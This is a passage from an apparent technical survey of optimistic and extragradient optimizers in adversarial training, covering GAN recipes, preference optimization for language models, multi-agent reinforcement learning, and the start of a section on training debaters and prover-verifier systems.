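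This example is only limited evidence against extragradient. Its only stationary point is the origin, where y could gain by moving, so the game has no equilibrium. The result also depends on small steps. With a constant step size η and no noise, extragradient adds an inward pull that outweighs the added term near the origin when η is greater than ε. At ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1, extragradient converges to the origin.

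The second example does have a good solution, near x = 0.08 and y = 0.4. Two cycles surround it. The inner one repels the players, so a pair that starts outside that cycle moves away from the solution, even though it is stable for pairs that start nearby. Extragradient is unlikely to reach it from a distant starting point.

The alternatives to extrapolation don't avoid these cycles either. Hsieh and colleagues found that Adam-type methods failed on both games and that some approached points where the players' roles were reversed. The uniform average of the weights can converge, but to a point that isn't stationary. The examples therefore weaken any argument that relies on success in the product game, including those for negative momentum and averaging.

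Whether large GANs have such cycles remains open, and Hsieh and colleagues don't present them as the main cause of failed training. Berard and colleagues found small gradients at the end of their runs, which suggests that their networks were near stationary points rather than on a cycle that contains none. But they examined the best-performing weights, so their measurements can't rule out cycles in runs that failed.

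## Who adopted these optimizers, and why most practitioners did not

Optimistic and extragradient optimizers are hard to find in the training recipes of the best-known image GANs. Feng and colleagues write that most GAN studies train with Adam, but they cite only three papers, and one of these, the original WGAN paper, switched from Adam to RMSProp. The published recipes are better evidence, and they largely support the claim.

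### What the published recipes contain

In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained BigGAN with Adam at β1 = 0. They made two discriminator updates per generator update and generated images from an exponential moving average of the generator's weights. They used spectral normalization in both networks instead of a gradient penalty.

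The StyleGAN series took its settings from an older model, ProGAN. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) keeps ProGAN's Adam settings and generator EMA. For face photos, it replaces WGAN-GP with the non-saturating loss and R1, the zero-centered gradient penalty on real data. *Feature Statistics Mixing Regularization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) gives the official settings of the next version, StyleGAN2, as Adam with β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.99.

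Two text-to-image GANs from 2023 use the same β1 and β2: GigaGAN, from *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, and *StyleGAN-T*, whose larger generator has about a billion weights. GigaGAN trains with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt StyleGAN2 with newer network designs. Their model, R3GAN, also uses Adam with β1 = 0, along with R1 and R2, which applies the R1 penalty to generated data.

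By then most image generation had moved to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many denoising steps. Adversarial training returned as a way to distill such a model into a generator that needs only one or a few steps. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists five methods of this kind for images and video. The distillation recipes vary more than those of the older GANs. *You Only Sample Once* (2024) uses β1 = 0.9 for the generator and 0 for the discriminator, while *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a family of image and video models, uses RMSProp for both networks. *DMAD* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distills image and video models with one discriminator update per generator update.

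| Model | Optimizer | β1 | Other stabilizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN, 2018 | Adam | 0 | spectral normalization, EMA |
| StyleGAN2, 2019 | Adam | 0 | R1, EMA |
| GigaGAN, 2023 | AdamW | 0 | R1, EMA |
| *StyleGAN-T*, 2023 | Adam | 0 | EMA |
| *You Only Sample Once*, 2024 | Adam or AdamW | 0.9 generator, 0 discriminator | EMA |
| R3GAN, 2025 | Adam | 0 | R1, R2, EMA |
| *Kandinsky 5.0*, 2025 | RMSProp | no momentum average | noise added to the discriminator's inputs |

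These are prominent models rather than a random sample. Their developers adopted low momentum and weight averaging, usually added a penalty, and left out extrapolation. For example, Mescheder and colleagues cite Gidel and colleagues as one precedent for weight averaging, but they trained with RMSProp and no extragradient step.

### Inherited settings

Developers rarely discuss game optimizers, so most explanations of why they don't use them are inferences. Huang and colleagues come closest to stating a reason. They acknowledge that negative momentum can improve GAN training, but they set β1 to zero because the best negative value would be another difficult setting to tune. Mescheder and colleagues likewise favored a moving average partly because it introduced fewer settings.

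This reason applies to Lookahead, which adds k and α, and to the double-step-size extragradient method, which adds a second step size. It applies less to optimistic Adam, which adds no settings because its correction has fixed coefficients, although the learning rate may still need retuning.

The papers give much better evidence that researchers reused optimizer settings from earlier work. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), which introduced StyleGAN3, takes its discriminator learning rate, batch size and EMA decay from earlier configurations and never changes them. *Adversarial Generation of Continuous Images* (2020) replaces StyleGAN2's generator but leaves the optimizers and losses unchanged. Huang and colleagues built R3GAN on StyleGAN3's code and kept StyleGAN2's optimizer settings while they compared designs. The practice has also spread beyond images to *Temporal Difference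 Flows* (2025), which predicts an agent's future states and includes a GAN baseline based on R3GAN's recommendations, including the schedule for Adam's β2.

Copying optimizer settings makes sense when a paper introduces a new generator, because changing the optimizer too would make it unclear which change helped. It also means that later models keep the first model's settings, even if those were arbitrary. ProGAN and *Training GANs with Optimism* appeared within a week of each other in October 2017, so ProGAN's developers were very unlikely to have considered optimistic Adam. Several generations of StyleGAN then inherited ProGAN's settings.

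Some teams that inherited Adam still experimented with optimization. Brock and colleagues tried seven learning rates for the generator and seven for the discriminator, in all 49 combinations, and between one and six discriminator updates per generator update. They also tested values of β1 from 0.1 to 0.5 for the discriminator, which had a light regularizing effect but didn't significantly improve the results. Huang and colleagues found that β2 = 0.999 made their ImageNet models unstable. All of these experiments used Adam. Brock and colleagues also published a long list of ideas that failed, which includes neither optimistic nor extragradient updates, although papers on both were available by then.

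### Small gains and small benchmarks

Developers may have skipped extrapolation because other changes seemed likely to help more. They could, for example, use a larger batch instead of computing extragradient's second gradient. When Brock and colleagues doubled BigGAN's batch from 1,024 to 2,048 images, the Inception score rose from 63.0 to 76.9 and FID fell from 14.9 to 12.4. Making the layers 50% wider brought the scores to 93.0 and 9.5. On CIFAR-10 ResNets, ExtraAdam's FID was two to three points better than Adam's. FID differences on different datasets aren't directly comparable, but the gains from larger batches and networks came from a large ImageNet model, the setting these developers cared about.

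To develop R3GAN, Huang and colleagues first stripped StyleGAN2 of its special features, which raised its FID on 256 × 256 faces from 7.5 to 12.5. Their new loss then lowered FID by only 0.8, and new network designs lowered it by a further 4.6. In Yu and colleagues' distilled text-to-image model, removing the part of the discriminator that uses real data raised FID from 14.5 to 21.4. Changes to losses and architectures could affect FID this much, so an optimizer that had improved small CIFAR-10 models by a few points was not an obvious priority.

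Developers of large models also had reason to distrust results from small ones. Brock and colleagues report that BigGAN became unstable under settings that had been stable at small scale, and conclude that large models have to be studied directly. The published evidence for optimistic Adam and ExtraAdam at that time came mainly from CIFAR-10 and toy problems. The small size of these benchmarks is therefore a plausible explanation for why developers of large models did not adopt the optimizers, though Brock and colleagues were writing about stability in general.

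However, BigGAN also shows that the ordinary recipe had not made training stable. Its ImageNet runs eventually collapsed, so the paper reports results from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. An R1 penalty at the suggested strength of 10 prevented collapse but reduced the Inception score by 45%. At a strength of 1, the lowest that prevented sudden collapse, the score fell by 20%. An optimizer that stabilized training without lowering the score would have been valuable.

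Extrapolation probably would not have prevented BigGAN's collapse, which doesn't look much like rotation. Brock and colleagues restarted training from checkpoints 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before a collapse and changed one setting at a time. Changing Adam's momentum terms or resetting its averages usually made no difference, and increasing momentum could cause immediate collapse. The discriminator had memorized much of its training set. It classified over 98% of training images correctly but only 50% to 55% of unseen ones, about as well as guessing. When they trained on a subset of JFT-300M with 292 million images, the models remained stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations without a new optimizer. This suggests that the amount of data mattered more than the update rule.

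R3GAN is a second case in which developers fixed a divergence without changing the optimizer, this time by adding a gradient penalty. On Stacked MNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common combinations of digits, training with the R1 penalty alone diverged early at every strength from 0.1 to 100. The discriminator's gradient exploded on generated images, where R1 doesn't penalize it. Adding R2 made training stable, and the generator then produced all 1,000 combinations. A developer whose training is already stable has less reason to try another optimizer, although Huang and colleagues didn't test whether extrapolation would have worked too.

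### The cost in gradients and memory

Computation matters to the people who train these models. R3GAN took about three weeks on eight GPUs to learn 256 × 256 faces, so the same number of ExtraAdam updates would take about six weeks. StyleGAN2's developers avoided even a much smaller amount of extra computation by computing R1 only once every 16 mini-batches. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) reports that this saves time and memory and does no harm.

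Video distillation has the same constraint. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) introduced APT, which turns a diffusion model into a one-step video generator. According to *SeedVR2* (2025), which adapts APT to restoring damaged video, APT approximates R1 so that training doesn't have to differentiate through a gradient.

But developers do compute extra gradients when they expect a benefit. BigGAN computes three network gradients per cycle, two for the discriminator and one for the generator, compared with four for ExtraAdam at a 1:1 ratio. DMD2, a widely used distillation method, updates an auxiliary network called the critic five times for each generator update. Yu and colleagues criticize this extra computation and replace the critic with a discriminator that needs one update. Huang and colleagues instead accepted more computation by applying both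 penalties on every mini-batch. When they applied them on every eighth mini-batch, FID became slightly worse on real photos, and training failed completely on Stacked MNIST and several two-dimensional problems.

The extra computation for a second gradient helps explain why developers passed over ExtraAdam, but not why they passed over optimistic Adam or PastExtraAdam, which compute one gradient per update.

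Memory use is an even weaker explanation for why most practitioners did not adopt optimistic Adam. Optimistic Adam generally stores one more vector than Adam, with one entry per weight. GigaGAN's text-to-image generator and discriminator have about 1.03 billion weights in total, so this vector would take about 4.1 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. When β1 = 0, Adam's running average of gradients is just the current gradient and doesn't need to be stored. Optimistic Adam can then store the previous scaled step in its place and use no more memory than a standard implementation of Adam.

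ExtraAdam can't avoid the additional memory so easily, because it has to keep a copy of the original weights during the trial step. For the largest model that Yu and colleagues distill, which has 33 billion weights, that copy takes 132 gigabytes at 32-bit precision and would have to be split across several GPUs.

### Penalties, many devices and missing software

Penalties computed only on some steps could interfere with the optimistic update, because they make the gradient jump from one step to the next. Suppose a penalty has gradient P and is applied every sixteenth step at sixteen times its normal weight. Ignoring Adam's scaling, the optimistic rule adds 32P at that step and subtracts 16P at the next. The total is correct, but the discriminator first moves twice as far as intended and then halfway back. Applying the correction only to the adversarial loss would avoid this. The problem doesn't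 arise in R3GAN, which computes its penalties on every mini-batch, or in BigGAN, which has none.

Distributed training may also have discouraged adoption. Devices that share a mini-batch must combine their gradients before each step, so ExtraAdam doubles communication as well as computation. BigGAN's generator also normalizes its activations with statistics collected across all devices, up to 512 processor cores, and the trial step would need its own set. Developers have not given either complication as a reason for avoiding ExtraAdam. Optimistic Adam avoids both because it never computes a gradient at a separate trial point.

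Software support is uneven. Optax, an optimizer library for the JAX framework, includes optimistic gradient descent and optimistic Adam. PyTorch's built-in optimizers include neither optimistic Adam nor ExtraAdam, and its version of Adam rejects negative values of β1. A developer who wants to try ExtraAdam also has to change the training loop as well as the optimizer, because in the usual loop each gradient leads directly to one update.

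The lack of software probably discouraged casual experiments, but it can't have stopped the teams behind the major models. They wrote their own penalties, normalization layers and training schedules, many of which are more complicated than optimistic Adam.

### The move to diffusion models

The success of diffusion models helps explain why few people later reconsidered the choice of optimizer for GANs. A diffusion model trains a single network on a fixed denoising loss, so it avoids the cycling between two players that these optimizers were designed to reduce. Huang and colleagues add that GANs' reputation for being difficult to train has held back research on them. But diffusion models succeeded too late to explain the original choice, since BigGAN and the first two versions of StyleGAN date from 2018 and 2019, when GANs still led image generation.

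Training is unstable again in adversarial distillation, which gave game optimizers a second opportunity, but three papers addressed the instability without changing the update rule. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* reports that direct adversarial training of a diffusion model collapsed. It first distills the model with a squared-error loss, which gave blurry samples but a good starting point. *Kandinsky 5.0* adds noise to images before passing them to the discriminator, which improved stability significantly. *Phased One-Step Adversarial Equilibrium for Video Diffusion Models* (2025) uses an EMA with β = 0.995 to stabilize adversarial training.

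Distillation may also suffer less from rotation, because the generator starts from a trained model and the adversarial phase can be short. *You Only Sample Once* generally needs fewer than 30,000 iterations to retrain all the weights of a text-to-image model, compared with 1.35 million for GigaGAN's base text-to-image model. The momentum settings in *You Only Sample Once* would make the two players spiral outwards on the product game, even with alternating updates. The method still trains successfully, probably because its losses provide enough curvature to prevent this or because training ends before the drift matters.

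Prediction might help with one problem, the instability that Yu and colleagues describe in DMD training when the critic falls behind the changing generator. DMD2, which improves on DMD, reduces this instability by updating the critic more often. An optimizer that anticipates the next gradient could in principle reduce the lag, but Yu and colleagues solve the problem by changing the losses.

### Where optimistic Adam did catch on

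Optimistic Adam found more users in adversarial statistics. Economists often want to know how a variable X, such as price, affects an outcome Y, such as sales, when hidden factors influence both. An instrumental variable Z, for example a tax on suppliers, affects Y only through X. If g(X) is the correct effect, the error Y − g(X) should be unrelated to any function of Z.

Bennett, Kallus and Schnabel (2019), in *Deep Generalized Method of Moments for Instrumental Variable Analysis*, turn this condition into a game called DeepGMM. One network represents g, while a critic f looks for a function of Z that still predicts the error. The critic maximizes, and g minimizes,

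E[f(Z)(Y − g(X))] − ¼E[f(Z)²r²],

where r is the error under an earlier estimate of g. They train both networks with optimistic Adam. Dikkala, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models*, use it for the neural-network version of a similar game. One of the authors, Vasilis Syrgkanis, had also helped to write *Training GANs with Optimism*, so the method had a direct route into this field.

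The DeepGMM game is much closer to the theory than an image GAN is. Considered as a game between functions rather than network weights, it is linear in g and concave in f. The simplest version, with g(x) = θx and f(z) = φz, shows what this means for the optimizer. If E[ZX] and E[Z²r²] both equal 1 and the true effect is θ*, the objective becomes

(θ* − θ)φ − ¼φ².

This is the product game with curvature for the critic. The curvature makes ordinary gradient steps converge, but halving the squared distance to the solution takes about 11 simultaneous updates at their best step size of 0.25. It takes only one optimistic update at a step size of 0.5, or one ordinary alternating update at a step size of 1. The calculation leaves out noise and Adam's scaling, but it suggests that optimism works well on such problems without being necessary.

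Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) also use optimistic Adam for imitation learning in *Of Moments and Matching*. They train a policy to behave like an expert while training a discriminator to find measurable differences between the two. The game resembles a WGAN, with behavior in place of images. Its objective is linear in the discriminator's function and in how often the policy visits each situation, but not in the weights of the networks that represent them.

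These papers mainly compare ways of estimating an effect or imitating an expert, so a good result for a method such as DeepGMM reflects its objective as well as its optimizer. They show that optimistic Adam can work in such games, but not that it beats an equally tuned Adam with β1 = 0.

Domain-adversarial training offers a more direct comparison of optimizers, though not of optimistic ones. A classifier learns from labeled data in one domain, such as product photos, and has to work in another, such as snapshots. A discriminator is trained to identify the domain from the classifier's internal features, and the feature network is trained to prevent this. In *Domain Adversarial Training* (2022), Acuna, Law and colleagues replaced gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which combine gradients from several trial points to follow more closely the path that infinitely small steps would take.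 They report improvements of up to 3.5% with less than half as many training iterations.

The second-order version of Runge–Kutta computes two gradients per update, as extragradient does, but on the product game each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η⁴/4. At η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by only 0.25% in 100 updates, whereas extragradient reduces it to 37% of its starting value. Runge–Kutta methods remove nearly all the outward drift caused by large steps but add little inward pull. They help when the underlying path already leads to a solution, as it may when a classification loss supplies curvature. Halving the number of iterations only makes up for computing a second gradient per update, and the fourth-order version computes four. The result is good evidence that step accuracy can matter in adversarial training outside image generation, but it doesn't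 support optimistic Adam specifically.

The instrumental-variable and imitation games share several features that could explain why researchers adopted optimistic Adam for them. Their networks are usually much smaller than those of large image GANs, so trying another optimizer takes little compute. Their objectives resemble the games in the convergence theorems, and they had no established training recipe comparable to StyleGAN's. The DeepGMM calculation gives little support to the idea that these games need optimism more than GANs do, since the critic's built-in curvature already damps the rotation. The more likely explanation is therefore the lack of an established recipe, combined with the involvement of researchers who knew the method well. Training DeepGMM with alternating Adam at β1 = 0 and with optimistic Adam, each with its own learning-rate search, would test whether the choice of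 optimizer affects the estimates.

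## Optimistic and extragradient updates for language models and self-play agents

A GAN's generator gets its gradient directly through the discriminator. Players that choose words or moves have no such gradient, so training has to sample actions and estimate a gradient from how well they did. These estimates are noisy, and a second gradient per update can require new samples as well as more computation. Results from games of this kind are also the closest existing evidence on training debaters against each other.

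### Preference optimization as a game

Developers often fine-tune a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. The standard approach gives every response a single score, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Combining many people's preferences can produce such cycles, even if each person is consistent.

The game approach replaces the scores with a game between two policies, which are distributions over possible responses. Both policies answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its response. The payoffs sum to one, and a policy at the equilibrium wins at least half the time against any opponent. Since the game is the same for both players, a single network can play against itself.

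A common method for such games is mirror descent, which raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its win rate against the current policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the policy spirals away from the equilibrium, as gradient steps do on the product game. Near the equilibrium, where all three moves are equally likely, each update of size η multiplies the squared distance from it (in log-probabilities) by 1 + η²/12.

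If the preferences contain no cycles, the training dynamics may not rotate. Suppose the probability that y beats y′ is ½ + r(y) − r(y′) for some score r. Changing the opponent then shifts every response's win rate by the same amount, so the best direction for the policy stays the same. Looking ahead to the opponent's next policy therefore has no effect.

### Extragradient Preference Optimization

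Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, add a trial step to mirror descent. Let θ be the log-weights of the responses, w(θ) their win rates against the policy that θ defines, and θ_ref the log-weights of a reference policy, usually the model before preference training. EGPO computes

uₜ = θₜ + η[w(θₜ) − τ(θₜ − θ_ref)]

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η[w(uₜ) − τ(θₜ − θ_ref)].

The second term pulls the policy towards the reference with strength τ. Both lines compute this pull at θₜ, so only the opponent moves to the trial point. Mirror descent with the same pull uses only the first line, so comparing against it isolates the effect of the second line unusually well.

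The pull also damps rotation, so the benefit of the trial step depends on τ and η. The table shows how many updates each method needs to halve the squared distance to the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, from a nearby start and without noise. The reference policy chooses all three moves equally often. Each EGPO update computes two gradients.

| Pull τ | Mirror descent, η = 0.1 | EGPO, η = 0.1 | Mirror descent, η = 1 | EGPO, η = 1 |
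|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.01 | about 590 | about 240 | diverges | 7 |

With small steps and the stronger regularization, EGPO needs a few fewer updates than mirror descent but nearly twice as many gradients. It helps much more when the regularization is weak or the steps are large. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with ten responses and random preferences, where EGPO's advantage was largest at τ = 0.01 and mirror descent performed about as well under stronger regularization.

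EGPO's last policy provably approaches the equilibrium of the regularized game. Each update multiplies the error bound by 1 − ητ, down to a level that depends on the noise. But the proof requires the step size η to be at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With ten responses and τ = 0.1, the error bound halves about every 146 updates at best. A language model has so many possible responses that the permitted step size is practically zero, so the theorem can't be used to predict how fast EGPO trains one.

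### The language-model test

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. A second copy of the model, trained on public preference data, judged responses in both training and evaluation. They ran each method for ten epochs and measured how often its responses beat those of the reference policy. Nash-MD, an earlier method, trains the current policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy.

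| Epoch | Mirror descent | Nash-MD | EGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 56.7% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 63.3% | 61.3% | 70.3% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 65.3% | 74.4% |
| 5 | 70.1% | 69.8% | 76.9% |
| 8 | 71.8% | 72.8% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 72.9% | 75.2% |

In direct comparisons between the two best checkpoints of each method, EGPO won 56% to 58% of the time against mirror descent and 53% to 56% against Nash-MD.

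Training for the same number of epochs doesn't necessarily take the same amount of computation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that EGPO effectively uses two iterations for each update. An epoch takes about the same computation for every method if those iterations use different batches, but otherwise EGPO may compute twice as many gradients. The extra computation wouldn't explain the result, because EGPO had a higher win rate after three epochs than any baseline reached in ten, and so stays ahead even if each of its epochs counts double. This is stronger evidence than most of the GAN comparisons offer.

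The tuning is less convincing because every method used the same peak learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the same AdamW settings, including β1 = 0.9. Mirror descent leveled off at 70% to 73%, so training it for longer probably wouldn't have helped, but a different learning rate might have. The high β1 also makes it doubtful that EGPO won by removing rotation. On the product game, ExtraAdam stops spiraling inwards once β1 exceeds about 0.41, and momentum of 0.9 would outweigh a one-step prediction.

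It isn't clear that this game had much rotation. One method did worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD in direct comparison, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a sign of non-transitive preferences. However, both methods beat the reference, so the three policies don't form a cycle. The direct margins were also under four percentage points, and each win rate came from 1,000 pairs of responses to only 100 prompts. EGPO's lead over mirror descent is promising but needs replication, because each method was trained only once.

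Noise is another reason to doubt that prediction caused the gain. With 64 independent win-or-lose judgments, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about six percentage points. A single small update usually changes the policy's win rates by much less, so most of the difference between the trial gradient and the final one would be noise. The correction can still be right on average, but its effect accumulates only over many updates.

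### Optimistic mirror descent

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, use the previous win rates instead of computing new ones at a trial point. Their method, Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), keeps a base policy π′ and a playing policy π. Apart from constants that make the probabilities sum to one, an iteration computes

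log π′ₜ₊₁ = log π′ₜ + ηwₜ

log πₜ₊₁ = log π′ₜ₊₁ + ηwₜ,

where wₜ contains the win rates against πₜ. This is extrapolation from the past, applied to log-probabilities. Eliminating π′ gives the optimistic update, a step along 2wₜ − wₜ₋₁.

In practice, the playing policy generates eight responses per prompt, and a preference model compares them to pick a winner and a loser. ONPO then trains the network twice on these pairs, once for each line above. It therefore needs no more responses or judgments than ordinary mirror descent, but about twice as much training.

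The experiments started from fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The baselines were iterative DPO, which assumes that each response has a score, and two self-play methods, SPPO and INPO. INPO, from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, is the closest comparison because it is based on ordinary mirror descent. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard scores are percentage win rates against a fixed model's answers, with GPT-4 as the judge, while MT-Bench scores are ratings out of ten.

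| Starting model and method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, iterative DPO | 32.0 | 22.2 | 7.35 |
| Mistral, SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 7.51 |
| Mistral, INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 7.46 |
| Mistral, ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 7.68 |
| Llama, iterative DPO | 28.3 | 31.9 | 8.34 |
| Llama, SPPO | 38.5 | 32.9 | 8.23 |
| Llama, INPO | 44.2 | 37.0 | 8.28 |
| Llama, ONPO | 48.6 | 36.4 | 8.40 |

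ONPO beats INPO in five of the six comparisons, including both on AlpacaEval, where it leads by 7.5 and 4.4 points. Zhang and colleagues connect these gains to their theorem, which bounds the duality gap. This gap measures how far an opponent can push the win rate away from one half. After T iterations, the gap for the average of all policies is at most 4√D/T with ONPO and 4√D/√T with mirror descent, where D measures how far any policy could be from the starting one.

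The theorem can't explain gains in such short runs. The Mistral run lasted three iterations and the Llama run five. If the starting model can produce a 50-token response in which each token has probability 0.1, D is at least 115, and ONPO's bound exceeds 1, the largest possible gap, for the first 42 iterations. The theorem also applies to the average policy, but the experiments used the last one.

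A simpler explanation is that ONPO moves further from the starting model. After three rounds of data, its playing policy has taken the equivalent of four steps, because the update counts the latest win rates twice, while mirror descent with the same η has taken three. INPO also pulls the policy towards the reference policy, which ONPO does not, so the two methods differ in more than optimism.

The tuning doesn't rule out this explanation, because Zhang and colleagues searched five values of η for ONPO but describe no such search for the baselines. On Mistral, ONPO still beat every baseline's reported score when they lowered η by a third, which is some evidence that the longer step wasn't all that mattered. Running INPO with larger steps and a weaker pull would test this more directly.

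### How a pull towards a reference stops rotation

Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced, damps rotation without predicting the opponent. Each update chooses the policy π that maximizes

expected value − τ KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ πₜ).

The last term keeps the new policy close to the current policy, and the middle term pulls the new policy towards a fixed policy ρ, called the magnet. When the magnet gives every action the same probability, the pull has the same effect as an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random.

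The product game shows how this works. If both players feel a pull of strength τ towards a reference point, each magnetic update multiplies the squared distance to the resulting solution by

(1 + η²)/(1 + ητ)².

The numerator is the outward drift of ordinary gradient steps, and the denominator is the inward pull. With η = τ = 0.1, the factor is 0.990. Extragradient has the same factor at that step size but needs two gradients per update instead of one.

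The disadvantage is that the pull moves the solution. With τ = 0.1, the players settle about a tenth as far from the true equilibrium as the reference point is. With τ = 1, convergence is much faster, and the best step size halves the squared distance to the solution with each update, but that solution is 71% as far from the true equilibrium as the reference point is. A zero-centered gradient penalty in a GAN avoids this trade-off.

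*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) removes most of the bias by updating the reference. MPO trains for a fixed number of iterations, makes the current policy the new reference and repeats. In the product game with τ = 0.1, each new reference cuts the distance to the true equilibrium about tenfold if the players get close to the shifted solution before each change. Wang and colleagues prove that MPO converges to the equilibrium of the original preference game, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

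MPO was tested on a safety task with Gemma-2B, using three rounds of self-play. The table gives scores from a separate cost model, where lower means safer, and results from GPT-4o's comparisons of the trained model with the starting model. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost, HH-Harmless | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – | – |
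| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% | 21.7% |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% | 10.8% |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% | 9.6% |
| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% | 15.7% |

The version without self-play used the same number of prompts, so the changing opponent seems to matter. Updating the reference also worked better than keeping it fixed. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that training converges to the original equilibrium rather than a shifted one, but a new reference also lets the model move further from its starting point, which could help even if the training dynamics don't rotate. General ability improved only slightly, with four rounds raising Llama-3-8B's average on a set of difficult benchmarks from 33.16 to 33.95.

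In Zhou and colleagues' direct comparison, EGPO beat MPO only 50.6% to 53.1% of the time, much less often than it beat mirror descent. Their MPO run was also erratic. Its win rate against the reference policy stayed below 59% for six epochs, jumped to 71.9% in the seventh and fell to 66.3% by the tenth. Better settings for MPO might have closed the gap, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer extrapolation to well-tuned MPO.

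### Extragradient and Lookahead for several agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the opponents are usually small networks that act in simulated environments. Sidahmed and Chavdarova (2024) argue in *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that rotation is one reason results in this field vary so much between random seeds. They applied extragradient and Lookahead to MADDPG and MATD3, two standard algorithms that give each agent an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the agent's return. The actor and critic depend on each other's weights, so even a single agent is a two-player game.

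Their main method uses Lookahead, which periodically moves the current weights back towards saved ones. It moves all the networks back together, using separate fractions for actors and critics.

Sidahmed and Chavdarova report that these methods came closer to equilibrium strategies in rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, and improved teamwork in a predator–prey simulation. The two small games produce nearly pure rotation, so success there was likely given the theory. The predator–prey result is more informative because the agents have to cooperate as well as compete, and the game wasn't designed to display rotation.

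They also warn against judging agents by their rewards. Two players who always choose rock tie every round, so they earn the same average reward as two players at the equilibrium, yet an opponent who chooses paper beats either of them every time. The image scores used for GANs have a similar weakness.

### Generic policy gradients after careful tuning

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, avoided this weakness by measuring exploitability exactly. They wrote software that finds the best possible opponent for a trained policy, usually in 30 to 90 seconds, in five games with hidden information: Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe or small-board Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states, or distinct situations as a player sees them.

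They compared three generic policy-gradient methods with four algorithms designed for games. The generic methods were PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent. The specialized ones were:

- NFSP, which trains against an average of past policies.
- PSRO, which repeatedly adds a best response to a growing pool of policies.
- ESCHER, which adapts counterfactual regret minimization, a leading method for solving poker-like games.
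- R-NaD, which changes the rewards to pull policies towards a reference.

Many researchers had dismissed generic methods for these games because simple self-play can cycle. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that poor settings were to blame. For every algorithm and game, they tried 50 random configurations with three seeds each. They then reran the best five with ten new seeds so that lucky runs would not inflate the final results. The 7,000 runs, each 10 million steps long, took more than 345,000 CPU hours.

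The specialized algorithms did not outperform the generic ones in any of the five games. ESCHER was uncompetitive in all of them, and PSRO did well only occasionally. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes came close to the generic algorithms but usually had higher exploitability. PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent performed about equally well, and matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

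This doesn't show that rotation is harmless, because the three generic methods already had damping, like a GAN trained with ordinary Adam and a zero-centered penalty. All three include an entropy term, which pulls policies towards random play, and the search started from an entropy strength that had worked for magnetic mirror descent and is higher than single-agent training usually uses. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) give some theoretical support for this approach in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. They prove that a regularized policy-gradient method in self-play reaches a policy close to the regularized equilibrium at some point in training, though not necessarily at the end.

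Rudolph and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their result. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only one version of each specialized approach, although dozens exist. They also tuned the algorithms they expected to lose. All the methods seemed likely to keep improving after 10 million steps, so a longer run could change the ranking.

None of the seven algorithms was optimistic or extragradient, so the study doesn't show whether prediction would improve a tuned PPO. But like the GAN experiments, it shows that a specialized method's advantage can disappear once someone tunes the ordinary one. The comparisons that favor EGPO and ONPO don't rule this out, since neither describes a separate search over the baselines' learning rates. Ordinary methods are also stronger baselines here than in the early GAN experiments. Preference training and policy-gradient methods often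 include a pull towards a reference or random policy, and although it's there for other reasons, it already damps some of the rotation that prediction is meant to reduce.

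## What the record implies for training debaters, or provers and verifiers, together

Debate and prover–verifier games are proposed ways to check answers from a model more capable than its checker. In a debate, two models argue for different answers before a judge. In a prover–verifier game, a strong model argues for an answer and a weaker one decides whether to accept it. The players' objectives conflict, so their training could cycle, as GAN training can. Four papers describe in detail how researchers trained such systems, but none compares its method with an optimistic or extragradient one. The papers date from 2021 to 2024, so current practice may differ.

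### How researchers trained these systems

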